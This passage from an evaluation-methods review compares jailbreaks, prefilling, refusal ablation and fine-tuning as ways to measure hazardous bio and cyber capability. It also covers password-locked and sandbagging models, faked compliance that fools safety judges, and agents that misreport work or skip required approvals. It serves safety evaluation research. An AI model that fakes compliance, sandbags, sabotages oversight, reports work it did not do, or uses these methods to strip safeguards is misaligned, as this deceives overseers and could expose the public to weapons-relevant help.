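| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
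| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%.

Stronger models were better at decoding, which explains much of the trend, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used some kind of code. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or inserted instructions already reduced performance very little for every model above Haiku. Longer prompts generally reduced performance more, but unusual text did not once Zhu and colleagues accounted for length.

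This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found no benefit from larger models, but the two studies used different jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the original question recoverable, so a stronger model can recover it more often. If a jailbreak rewrites the question and drops a necessary number, even a stronger model can do little to recover that number.

The loss was much larger on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, compared with 8% to 15% on the short questions. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because the model was helpful-only.

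An evaluator might lose less performance than this. Zhu and colleagues pushed the agent to keep its work encoded throughout so that a monitor could not read it. Without that pressure, the agent decoded the instruction once and then worked in plain text, which would be fine in a test with no monitor to evade. But most of the jailbreaks that used no encoding also reduced performance by more than 10%, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

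### Correcting a score with harmless questions

An evaluator can estimate how much a particular jailbreak reduces a model's performance by applying it to harmless questions. These should resemble the hazardous ones in subject, length, answer format and difficulty. Difficulty is hard to match because the original model refuses the hazardous questions, so the evaluator may have to rely on experts' ratings.

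The questions should also need a similar amount of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning before answering raised a model's accuracy by about 1 point on biosecurity knowledge and 25 points on graduate-level science. In the stronger models, jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on tests where reasoning helped more, though five tests are too few to establish a rule.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the harmless questions right normally and 72% under the jailbreak, a loss of one tenth of its accuracy. If it gets 54% of the hazardous questions right under the same jailbreak, its estimated score without the loss is 54 / 0.9 = 60%. With 200 harmless questions and independent errors in the two runs, the 95% margin on the 8-point difference is also about 8 points, so the real loss could be anywhere from about 0 to 16 points. Asking the same questions in both runs should narrow the margin.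 A second jailbreak that lowers accuracy by a different amount provides a further check, because the two corrected scores should agree.

All of this assumes that the jailbreak reduces performance as much on hazardous questions as on harmless ones, an assumption that Zhu and colleagues also make and list as a limitation. It is doubtful because the model has no reason to hold back on harmless questions. On a hazardous question, a jailbreak might prevent an outright refusal, but the model might still be vague about the important step or deliberately give a false answer.

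*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studied such false answers in more than 80 models. The researchers gave each model a harmful request and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking compliance by giving a harmless answer. Many models often chose to fake compliance, while GPT-5 almost never did, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference. In a second experiment, they told models to fake compliance, and the answers fooled every automatic judge they tried, including StrongREJECT.

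The researchers suggested or ordered the faking, so these experiments don't show how often a jailbroken model would fake answers unprompted. But they show that an evaluator without an answer key could mistake a faked answer for a real one, or attribute its errors to inability. Probes on the models' activations did better, flagging over 99% of the faked answers and under 5% of ordinary ones in three open models with about 32 billion parameters. However, probes require access to the model's internals, and jailbreaks appeal mainly to people who lack that access.

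Questions that only look hazardous are a partial solution. Nikolić and colleagues rewrote school mathematics problems, whose correct answers were known, so that they seemed to be about topics like bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them because of its safety training. Jailbreaks cut its accuracy by up to 26% compared with versions about unicorns and magic potions. This design can detect some of the reluctance that harmless questions miss, but it still measures arithmetic, not weapons knowledge.

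Measuring directly how much a jailbreak lowers performance on hazardous tasks would require comparing the jailbroken model with a version that does not refuse. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such a version. An evaluator with that access would have little need for a jailbreak, but developers could make the comparison themselves and publish the drop in performance for outsiders to use.

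### Can a prompt change the model's conduct?

A jailbreak prompt, like a prefill, changes the model's context but not its weights. A prompt that casts the model as a harmful character could affect its behaviour well beyond the hazardous question.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this inside GPT-4o. One of the activation patterns they had linked to emergent misalignment is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that assign a persona. It distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Persona prompts may therefore share something with training on bad advice that other jailbreaks mostly lack.

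Context alone can also make a model's answers broadly misaligned. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's previous answers or as documents to consult. Misaligned answers were 30.0 percentage points more frequent for finance and 31.6 for sports when the advice appeared as previous answers, and stayed below 1% when it appeared as documents. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model shown the advice as previous answers recommended cutting off the person's social support.

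The effect survived when the researchers removed every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime. It occurred only when the advice was harmful; telling the model to continue in the style of safe advice caused no misalignment. The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Whether context endangers broader alignment seems to depend heavily on the model.

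These examples showed bad advice given to a user who had asked in good faith. Jailbreak prompts more often contain examples of compliance with a malicious user, which Liu and colleagues did not test. As with fine-tuning, the two kinds of example may have different effects.

How long a role lasts is also uncertain. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) assigned 275 roles to three open models and asked an unrelated question followed by a harmful one. The further a model's activations had moved from its usual assistant character in the first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The content of the role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon role led to more harmful answers. This experiment measured harmful compliance, so it provides no direct evidence about honesty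 or restraint.

Lu and colleagues found that in longer conversations without assigned roles, a model's distance from its assistant character depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its earlier distance. Assigned roles tend to fade too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

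A harmful role might therefore wear off once the evaluator moves on to ordinary work. In a long hazardous task, the role's side effects may fade, but the refusals may also return, and repeating the prompt would restore both the compliance and the side effects. It seems safer to change the framing or form of the request without using a malicious character.

### What success and failure tell an evaluator

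The best argument for testing with jailbreaks is that they are realistic. Most of the ones Zhu and colleagues used came from outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme or from expert red-teamers, including those at government institutes. A score under such a prompt estimates what an attacker with ordinary access could get from the model, after any loss of quality caused by the jailbreak, which a helpful-only model's score can't do.

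Attackers can also try many prompts. When Souly and colleagues picked the best of their 37 methods for each request, the score on GPT-4o rose from 0.74 to 0.95. A test with one jailbreak would miss this increase, but picking the best answer with an answer key may overstate what a novice could get, because a novice often can't tell which of several answers is correct.

An evaluator who wants to measure ability can do better than imitate an attacker. Some elaborate codes got past Anthropic's separate classifiers 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. An evaluator with the classifiers switched off could use a simpler prompt and avoid most of that loss. Attackers may soon be able to avoid most of it too, since one automated method evaded the classifiers at least 92% of the time with a loss below 5%.

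A jailbreak that produces correct answers shows that the model has the ability. If no jailbreak works, the evaluator sees only refusals and learns little about ability. This problem gets worse as safety training improves. Two of the automated attacks that Souly and colleagues tried worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the more capable GPT-4o. An evaluator who relied on them would have concluded that GPT-4o was less dangerous.

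## Which method shows most of what the model can do?

When refusals score zero, the observed score is the compliance rate multiplied by the competence given compliance. An intervention can raise the first figure while lowering the second, so the variant that refuses least may not score highest. Here are some invented results for one model on a test of 100 hazardous questions:

| Version | Compliance rate | Competence given compliance | Score |
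| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Under a jailbreak prompt | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| After refusal ablation | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The jailbreak prompt removes more refusals than ablation does but produces worse answers. To match the ablated model, the jailbroken model would need a competence of about 0.64 (0.61 / 0.95).

Competence can drop even when the intervention hasn't damaged the model. The original model attempted 40 questions and got 28 right. If the ablated version gets the same 28 right, plus 33 of 50 newly attempted questions, its competence falls from 0.70 to 0.68 only because the new questions are slightly harder. An evaluator can check for damage by comparing the two versions on the 40 questions that both attempted. If the jailbroken version gets only 18 of those 40 right, compared with the original's 28, harder questions can't explain the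 drop.

### Fine-tuning against ablation in six models

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared two of the four methods directly. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three reasoning models of the same sizes. Halloran fine-tuned one copy of each on 5,000 examples, of which 2% paired harmful requests with compliant answers and 98% were ordinary text from books. In a second copy, Halloran removed the refusal direction from the weights. These are the average changes from the original models:

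| Measure | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, instruction-tuned models | −62.3% | −74.4% |
| Refusals, reasoning models | −45.3% | −29.3% |
| General performance on seven benchmarks | −13.4% | −2.2% |
| Errors on TruthfulQA | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries with factual errors | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

The percentages are relative, so a refusal rate that falls from 80% to 40% counts as a fall of 50%.

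Fine-tuning removed more refusals than ablation in three of the six models, and ablation removed more in the other three. Fine-tuning's lead among the reasoning models comes mostly from the smallest, Qwen3 4B, where ablation cut refusals by only 13%. In the other two reasoning models, fine-tuning cut refusals by about 39% on average and ablation by about 37%. Ablation lowered general performance by an average of 0.3% in the instruction-tuned models and 4% in the reasoning models. In the reasoning Qwen3, it lowered performance more than fine-tuning did.

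The fine-tuned Qwen3 is a real example of a more compliant variant with a lower score. On StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests from the previous section, fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate from 81.2% to 34.8%, while ablation cut it only to 70.6%. Halloran also gave each version 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The fine-tuned version gave useful help on 60.1% of them, compared with 81.9% for the ablated version and 80.5% for the original.

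GPT-4o judged whether each cyberattack answer would help the attacker, but nobody ran the attacks, so an answer can count as helpful even if its code fails. Some models also refused few of the cyberattack requests to begin with. The original instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT requests but already helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, so neither method had much room to improve its score.

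Another of Halloran's tests comes closer to measuring working capability. For each of 200 goals, each version had up to 20 attempts to write a jailbreak that made a second model produce a specified harmful answer. An attack counted only if it affected the target, although a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the scoring. Across six models and two targets, ablation raised the success rate in all 12 comparisons, while fine-tuning lowered it in six. The ablated version succeeded more often than the fine-tuned one for every model except the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, whose fine-tuned version did better against both targets. Against one of them, it succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the ablated version.

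Halloran did not measure broader misalignment, such as whether the variants deceived users, exceeded their instructions or sought power. The two tests of factual errors come closest, but a model can also make false statements through incompetence, which is probably what happens when fine-tuning has made a model worse at nearly everything.

### How much of the damage came from the books?

Halloran's results compare two particular recipes fairly, but they don't show that fine-tuning on harmful-compliance answers has to do this much damage. The training data contained only about 100 harmful examples and 4,900 book passages, and Halloran trained on all of it five times at a fairly high learning rate (which sets how far each step changes the weights). A model that spends most of its training continuing book passages may well lose its ability to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's score on an instruction-following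 test fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning, whereas the ablated copy scored 80.3. Halloran did not include a control copy trained on the books alone, which would have shown how much of this loss came from training on harmful compliance.

The recipe comes from research on attackers who use a developer's fine-tuning service. There, the harmless text helps the harmful examples get past the developer's moderation. An evaluator who has the model's weights doesn't need to hide anything and can leave the harmless text out.

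Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did leave them out. They fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, stopping early, and compared the results with ablation. The same Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 73% accuracy on biosecurity questions in their tests, while Halloran's fine-tuned copy lost 10 points on a general knowledge exam. The exams differ, but this suggests that Halloran's recipe caused much of the loss.

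Fine-tuning did cause damage that a multiple-choice exam would not have shown. Dombrowski and colleagues also had a second model rate answers to 100 harmless, open-ended trivia questions. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.70, while the ablated version's fell only to 0.92.

### Compliance and knowledge in Llama 3

The toolkit is software for estimating what Dombrowski and colleagues call the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. For biology, they multiply two measurements. One is the compliance rate on 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. The other is accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam that uses mostly harmless questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. These are their results for Llama 3 models, with the products worked out from their figures:

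| Model | Original: compliance × accuracy | Fine-tuned: compliance × accuracy | Ablated: compliance × accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 0.02 × 0.57 = 0.01 | 0.58 × 0.57 = 0.33 | 0.67 × 0.56 = 0.38 |
| 3B | 0.03 × 0.66 = 0.02 | 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47 | 0.85 × 0.66 = 0.56 |
| 8B | 0.00 × 0.73 = 0.00 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.98 × 0.74 = 0.73 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15 | 0.78 × 0.82 = 0.64 | 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.81 |
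| 405B | 0.03 × 0.85 = 0.03 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 | No usable variant |

Accuracy hardly changes within a row, so ablation's lead comes entirely from compliance. The gap between the original and the variants grows with model size, mainly because larger models are more accurate. A tester who looked only at the originals would see nearly the same low score for the 1-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models.

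Fine-tuning came closer to ablation in the Qwen2.5 family. At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned version complied with 98% of the biology requests and the ablated version with 99%. Dombrowski and colleagues also could not find a suitable direction to ablate in the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, or make a good ablated version of the largest Llama.

The products are estimates because compliance and competence were measured on different questions. The identity at the start of this section is exact only when both are measured on the same test. If a model is less capable on questions about weapons than on harmless questions about the same science, the product will be too high, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator with a private set of hazardous questions and an answer key could avoid this error by measuring both compliance and competence on that set.

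For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator may not need to remove refusals at all. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the first token of its answer, and counted the most probable letter as its choice. This works even when the model would most likely refuse. The ablated models' accuracy was within 2 points of the originals' in every case, which suggests that refusals had masked little of the models' ability on this exam. However, the method needs access to the probabilities and gives the model no chance to reason first, so it could understate ability on hard questions.

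One control raises doubts about how much the harmful examples contributed to compliance. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way complied with 74% of the biology requests, slightly more than the version trained on harmful answers. The harmful examples made more difference in the 405-billion-parameter model, which complied with 80% of the biology requests after training on harmful answers and 60% after training on safe ones. On cybersecurity, the figures were 87% and 38%. If safe data can remove most refusals, an evaluator might avoid the risks of training on harmful answers, though the safe data also made the models' trivia answers worse. The researchers did not test whether safe data preserved broader alignment better than harmful data did.

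Published compliance rates don't reliably predict how often an evaluator's own variant will comply. After ablation, Llama 3.1 8B still refused nearly half of the harmful requests in Reblitz-Richardson's study but only 9.9% in Halloran's, and it complied with 98% of the biology requests in the toolkit study. The studies differed in their requests, graders and ablation details.

Compliance also depends on the form of the task. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) asked the original model for advice on 28 harmful tasks, and it refused every time. When they gave it tools and told it to carry out the tasks, it completed 18 and refused only 7. After ablation, it refused or otherwise failed only 2, with a small, statistically insignificant drop in performance on harmless tasks. A compliance rate from chat questions therefore shouldn't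 be used in an estimate for agentic work. Lermen and colleagues recommend testing refusals on the original model and hidden capability on an ablated version, and reporting the two separately.

### Abilities that training has hidden

Evaluators can see when a model refuses. But a model could also attempt every question and answer as if it were much less capable. Its compliance rate would then be 100%, and its low score would look like an accurate measure of its ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid models' abilities to test whether evaluators could recover them.

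Researchers trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write programs as poor as a 1-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the coding ability without the password. Because they knew how well the model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that ability each method recovered. This is impossible with an ordinary model, because nobody knows its full ability.

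Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count as reasonable. For example, a prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't give it a French–English dictionary.

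Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, including some locked with a different password. An evaluator might therefore be able to recover a hidden hazardous skill with harmless demonstrations, although these experiments did not involve hazardous skills.

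Poor demonstrations limit how much ability training can recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from an older model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full ability, however many examples were used. This matters for harmful-compliance data because evaluators may have to get the answers from a weak model that will write them, as Mushtaq and colleagues did. If evaluators can recognise good answers but not write them, they can use reinforcement learning instead. It often recovered most of the ability, but it was less dependable because it can only reward good answers if the model sometimes produces them.

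Prefilling can help here too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used two models trained to answer wrongly without a password. The second was also trained so that its internal representations differed when the password was absent. Prefilling partially recovered the suppressed ability without demonstrations or further training. There is no obvious way for refusal ablation to help with such models, since they answer wrongly instead of refusing.

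*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that its successes with training involved hidden abilities that researchers had planted, which may be easier to recover than abilities a model conceals for its own reasons. A password-locked model has learned a fixed habit, which a few good examples replace. But a deliberately sandbagging model might recognise the training as part of a test and adapt to it.

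### Removing refusals or teaching a skill

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities. The score then measures what the model could do with more training rather than what it can do now.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed refusals and trained hazardous skills in separate steps. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, they tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker with a budget of millions of dollars could. They first trained a version not to refuse by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and, with mild tuning, preserved the model's general ability. They then trained it further in particular skills. For biology, they taught the model to use a web browser while reasoning and gave it expert questions and laboratory protocols into which another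 model had inserted errors.

The biology tests show why this separation matters. On one set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the near-final version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The questions in the other biology tests were mostly harmless, and the model refused few of them. The model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to browsing.

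gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking challenges, and its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks where it had to chain several steps, it solved nothing without hints. Most of its failures were general ones, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early on a promising approach. Because there were no refusals to remove, refusal ablation, prefilling or a jailbreak prompt would probably have left the score unchanged or lowered it.

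It isn't always clear whether fine-tuning has recovered an ability or taught it. Che, Casper and colleagues tested models whose developers had tried to remove harmful knowledge, a process called unlearning (*Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, a page published by the UK's AI Security Institute). Fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. Such fast recovery suggests the knowledge was still there but doesn't prove it, because the fine-tuning data might supply some of it. The content of the data is a better guide than its quantity. Fifty-one examples about stock fraud and weapons can't contain the answers to a long virology exam, so a variant that passes the exam after that training must have learned the virology earlier.

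The studies in this section therefore answer different questions:

| Study | Why the original scores low | What the intervention does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halloran; Dombrowski and colleagues; Lermen and colleagues | It refuses | Removes refusals |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | It imitates a weaker model | Recovers a hidden ability |
| Che and colleagues | Unlearning has suppressed its knowledge | Recovers the knowledge, or possibly teaches some of it again |
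| Wallace and colleagues | It refuses some tests and lacks skill on others | Removes refusals, then tries to teach skill |

### Can a model comply without really trying?

Splitting the score into compliance and competence assumes that a model's answers reflect its full ability. A commenter on Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), who runs hazardous capability tests, disputes this. In the commenter's experience, a model that has stopped refusing may still be reluctant, and answers obtained with a jailbreak or with examples in the prompt are usually weaker than answers from a fine-tuned version. The difference is greatest for extreme requests, such as plans to kill enormous numbers of people. The commenter would expect a smaller difference on mild proxy tests like WMDP.

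The commenter offered no data, saying the tests were too sensitive to publish. Another reader replied that questions about hacking and biology are probably closer to ordinary crime than to the extreme cases. The commenter disagreed, since tests for weapons of mass destruction are about mass killing almost by definition. The commenter's claim is plausible but untested. Jailbreak prompts also damage harmless answers, which could explain part of it.

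If it is right, competence given compliance partly measures willingness. An evaluator could look for this by running two variants of the model on matched sets of harmless and hazardous questions. Suppose a jailbroken version and a fine-tuned version score 70% and 72% on the harmless questions, but 50% and 66% on the hazardous ones. The jailbreak itself seems to lower scores by about 2 points, so most of the 16-point difference on the hazardous questions needs another explanation. The jailbroken version may still be reluctant to answer, or fine-tuning may have taught the other version something about the hazardous subject, which the evaluator can check by looking at the training data.

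A base model, the version from before post-training, also refuses some harmful requests, so it can't serve as a comparison free of reluctance. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Two of the three may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers in their training text. The third, the first version of LLaMA 7B, was trained too early for that and still refused about half.

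### Why each score is a lower bound

If a variant answers a question correctly, and neither the prompt nor the training data supplied the answer, the original model had the ability to answer it. If the variant fails, the reason could be a remaining refusal, damage from the intervention, a lack of effort or a real lack of ability. Errors from the first three causes all push the score below the model's true ability, and nothing comparable pushes it above. So if *A* is the model's ability on a test and *Sₘ* is its score under method *m*, then apart from chance

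*A* ≥ *Sₘ* for every *m*, and therefore *A* ≥ max *Sₘ*

Each method's score is a lower bound on the model's ability, so the highest score is the most informative. In the invented example, the ablation result puts that ability at 0.61 or higher. The jailbreak's 0.43 is also a valid lower bound, but it adds nothing once the evaluator has the ablation result.

Counting the remaining refusals as correct answers does not give a reliable upper bound, because the calculation allows for refusals but not for damage to the answers. For the original model, it gives a range of 0.28 to 0.88, which contains the ablated version's score, but for the jailbroken version it gives 0.43 to 0.48, which excludes that score. A variant that refuses almost nothing can therefore produce a narrow range that is completely wrong.

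The highest score is the right one to report when the question is whether the model could be dangerous at all, for instance before a developer publishes its weights. A low score from a weak method could otherwise make the model look safe. Several conditions apply:

- The test needs an answer key or some other check that answers work. A grader who rewards confident nonsense can raise the score above the model's ability.
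- Guessing counts for something. On a four-option exam, a model with no knowledge and no refusals would get about 25%.
- If the evaluator has taught the model new skills, that score belongs in a separate column. It is a lower bound on what an attacker could train the model to do, and it may exceed what the original can do.
- Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose four methods each have a true score of 60% on a 60-question test. The standard error of each is about 6 points, so if their errors were independent, the best would average between 66% and 67%. The methods share the same questions, which makes the real inflation smaller. Choosing the method on half the questions and reporting its score on the other half removes the problem.

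An evaluator who wants to know what a customer could get from a public chat service should report the model's score using only methods available to that customer. To compare two models, the evaluator should try equally hard on both. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, which they note probably understated what the rivals could do.

Trying more methods helps most when they differ in kind. Che and colleagues ran 5 attacks that changed only the input and 6 internal attacks, which changed the weights or activations. A model's resistance to one attack was a good predictor of its resistance to others, so another similar jailbreak may add little. The success of the internal attacks also predicted the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back, and tended to overstate rather than understate the danger from them. An evaluator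 with access to the weights should therefore start with internal attacks and use prompts as a check. Neither Halloran nor Dombrowski and colleagues included prefilling or jailbreak prompts in their comparisons, so the evidence favours ablation over fine-tuning in most of the open models tested but does not rank all four methods.

Even the highest score is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity even after the malicious training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. The conclusion depends on the effort these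 researchers made, and a later team with better tools could get a higher score from the same weights.

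## How can a variant be checked for broader misalignment?

To check whether the variant is still honest and still stays within its instructions, an evaluator compares it with the original model on harmless requests. A high score on a hazardous test does not establish either.

### A paired test with a control

Almost any change to a model alters some of its answers, so the evaluator also needs a control, a copy of the original model that has had a harmless intervention of about the same size. The test then goes like this:

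1. Write the prompts and grading rules, and fix both before looking at any of the variant's answers.
2. Give all three models the same prompts, with the same system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and limit on answer length.
3. Remove the models' names and shuffle the answers, so that graders don't know which model wrote which.
4. Measure willingness to answer harmful requests on separate prompts, and keep the result out of the misalignment score.
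5. For each prompt, subtract the original's rate of bad answers from the variant's, and do the same for the control. Average each set of differences over all the prompts.

Some questions draw bad answers from almost any model. Giving the models the same prompts and subtracting their results prompt by prompt keeps those questions from distorting the comparison.

Suppose the original model gives bad answers 1.0% of the time, the control 1.8% and the variant 3.0%. The variant is 2.0 percentage points worse than the original, and about 0.8 of those points would probably have come from any similar intervention. The full 2.0 points matter for deciding whether to use the variant, since the evaluator will have to work with all of its faults. The control helps the evaluator work out how to fix them. If the control had worsened as much as the variant, the evaluator might try gentler training. If only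 the variant had worsened, the harmful answers in its training data would be the more likely cause.

For a fine-tuned variant, the control should be trained on benign requests, with the same training settings and the same number and length of examples as the variant. Its answers should also come from the same kind of writer, human or model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps of training on human-written data, some of it entirely benign. Both problems were smaller when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the same material first. A control trained on human-written answers would therefore be a poor match for a variant trained on a model's answers.

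Removing a random direction, the obvious control for refusal ablation, may disturb the model too little. If an activation *h* has *d* entries, its component along a random direction is typically about |*h*| / √*d*, or 1/64 of its length when *d* is 4,096. Its component along the refusal direction may be much larger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the rest of the model may also hardly use a random direction. In their own experiments, they used the difference between the model's activations at two random places in ordinary chats. The model produced both activations, so the difference probably lies among directions it uses. An evaluator could make several directions this way and keep those whose removal changes the activations about as much as refusal ablation does.

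A prefilled or jailbroken model is a variant only while the added text remains in its context, so the harmless test questions have to come later in the same conversation, after the model has answered a harmful request. The control conversation would replace the harmful request and its prefill with harmless text of the same length. If the jailbreak assigns the model a malicious role, the control could assign a harmless one.

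### Keeping the intended change out of the score

A workable rule is to grade a variant only on what the request did not ask for. Suggesting phishing to a user who asked for quick ways to make money counts as misalignment, but writing a phishing email on request is the compliance the evaluator built the variant to provide. If the variant also falsely assures the user that sending the email is legal, that lie counts toward the misalignment score.

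An evaluator should report how often a variant produces incoherent text separately from how often it gives misaligned answers. The grader that Wang and colleagues used first set aside refusals, incoherent text, satire and off-topic replies, then rated the remaining answers from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as misaligned. The researchers drew new answers to replace the ones set aside. This keeps incoherent text from being counted as misaligned, but the resulting rate describes only the valid answers. A variant that produces incoherent text 30% of the time is damaged even if none of its valid answers is misaligned.

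### What to put in the test set

A model can pass a test of obvious malice and still have learned to deceive. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their automatic tests, for example by skipping them. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the researchers' main test, a set of 44 open-ended questions. But it was more likely than a copy trained on honest answers to claim results from tools it did not have, sabotage oversight and invent facts about events after its training data ended.

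The test set therefore needs several kinds of prompt:

| What the prompts test | Example | What counts against the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | A user says they are bored | Cruel, illegal or dangerous suggestions |
| Honesty | A question that needs a tool the model lacks | A confident, invented answer |
| Power-seeking | A small task with far more system access than it needs | Using or keeping the extra access |
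| Conduct in agentic tasks | A long office task with a required approval | Skipping the approval, or reporting work it did not do |
| Sandbagging | A harmless exam, with a note that high scorers will face restrictions | A lower score than without the note |
| Conditional misalignment | Any of these, in the format of the intervention's own data | More bad answers than in the plain format |

Only five of the 44 questions (about 11%) concern power-seeking, and only four involve a vulnerable user. The researchers also built a set of 179 prompts that covers more kinds of behaviour.

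Agentic tasks reveal faults that single questions cannot. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) gives examples from long simulated tasks involving Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary safety-trained model rather than a variant. In one task, the model told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two people, though it had no email tool and had only written a file. In another, it emailed a vice-president directly, although its instructions said that a manager must review any report to senior executives.

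The sandbagging test compares each model's scores on a harmless exam with and without the note. Suppose the original scores 82% without the note and 81% with it, while the variant scores 80% without it and 71% with it. The variant's score drops by 9 points and the original's by 1, so the intervention seems to have added about 8 points of deliberate underperformance. The exam should resemble the hazardous one in subject and format. Even then, the test would miss a model that sandbags only on dangerous questions, or one that doesn't believe the note.

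An evaluator who has fine-tuned a variant on cyberattack requests should ask each harmless question twice, once on its own and once with the system prompt and format of the training data, to catch the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. It is also worth adding harmless questions from the same field, such as how to secure a home router, and asking some of them right after the variant has answered a harmful request.

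### How many answers are enough?

If the variant gives no bad answers in *n* independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its true rate *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a variant shows no misbehavior in 300 sampled answers, it could still misbehave in about 1% of its answers, which could matter in an agentic test with thousands of steps.

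Showing that the variant is worse than the original takes more. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists), using the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

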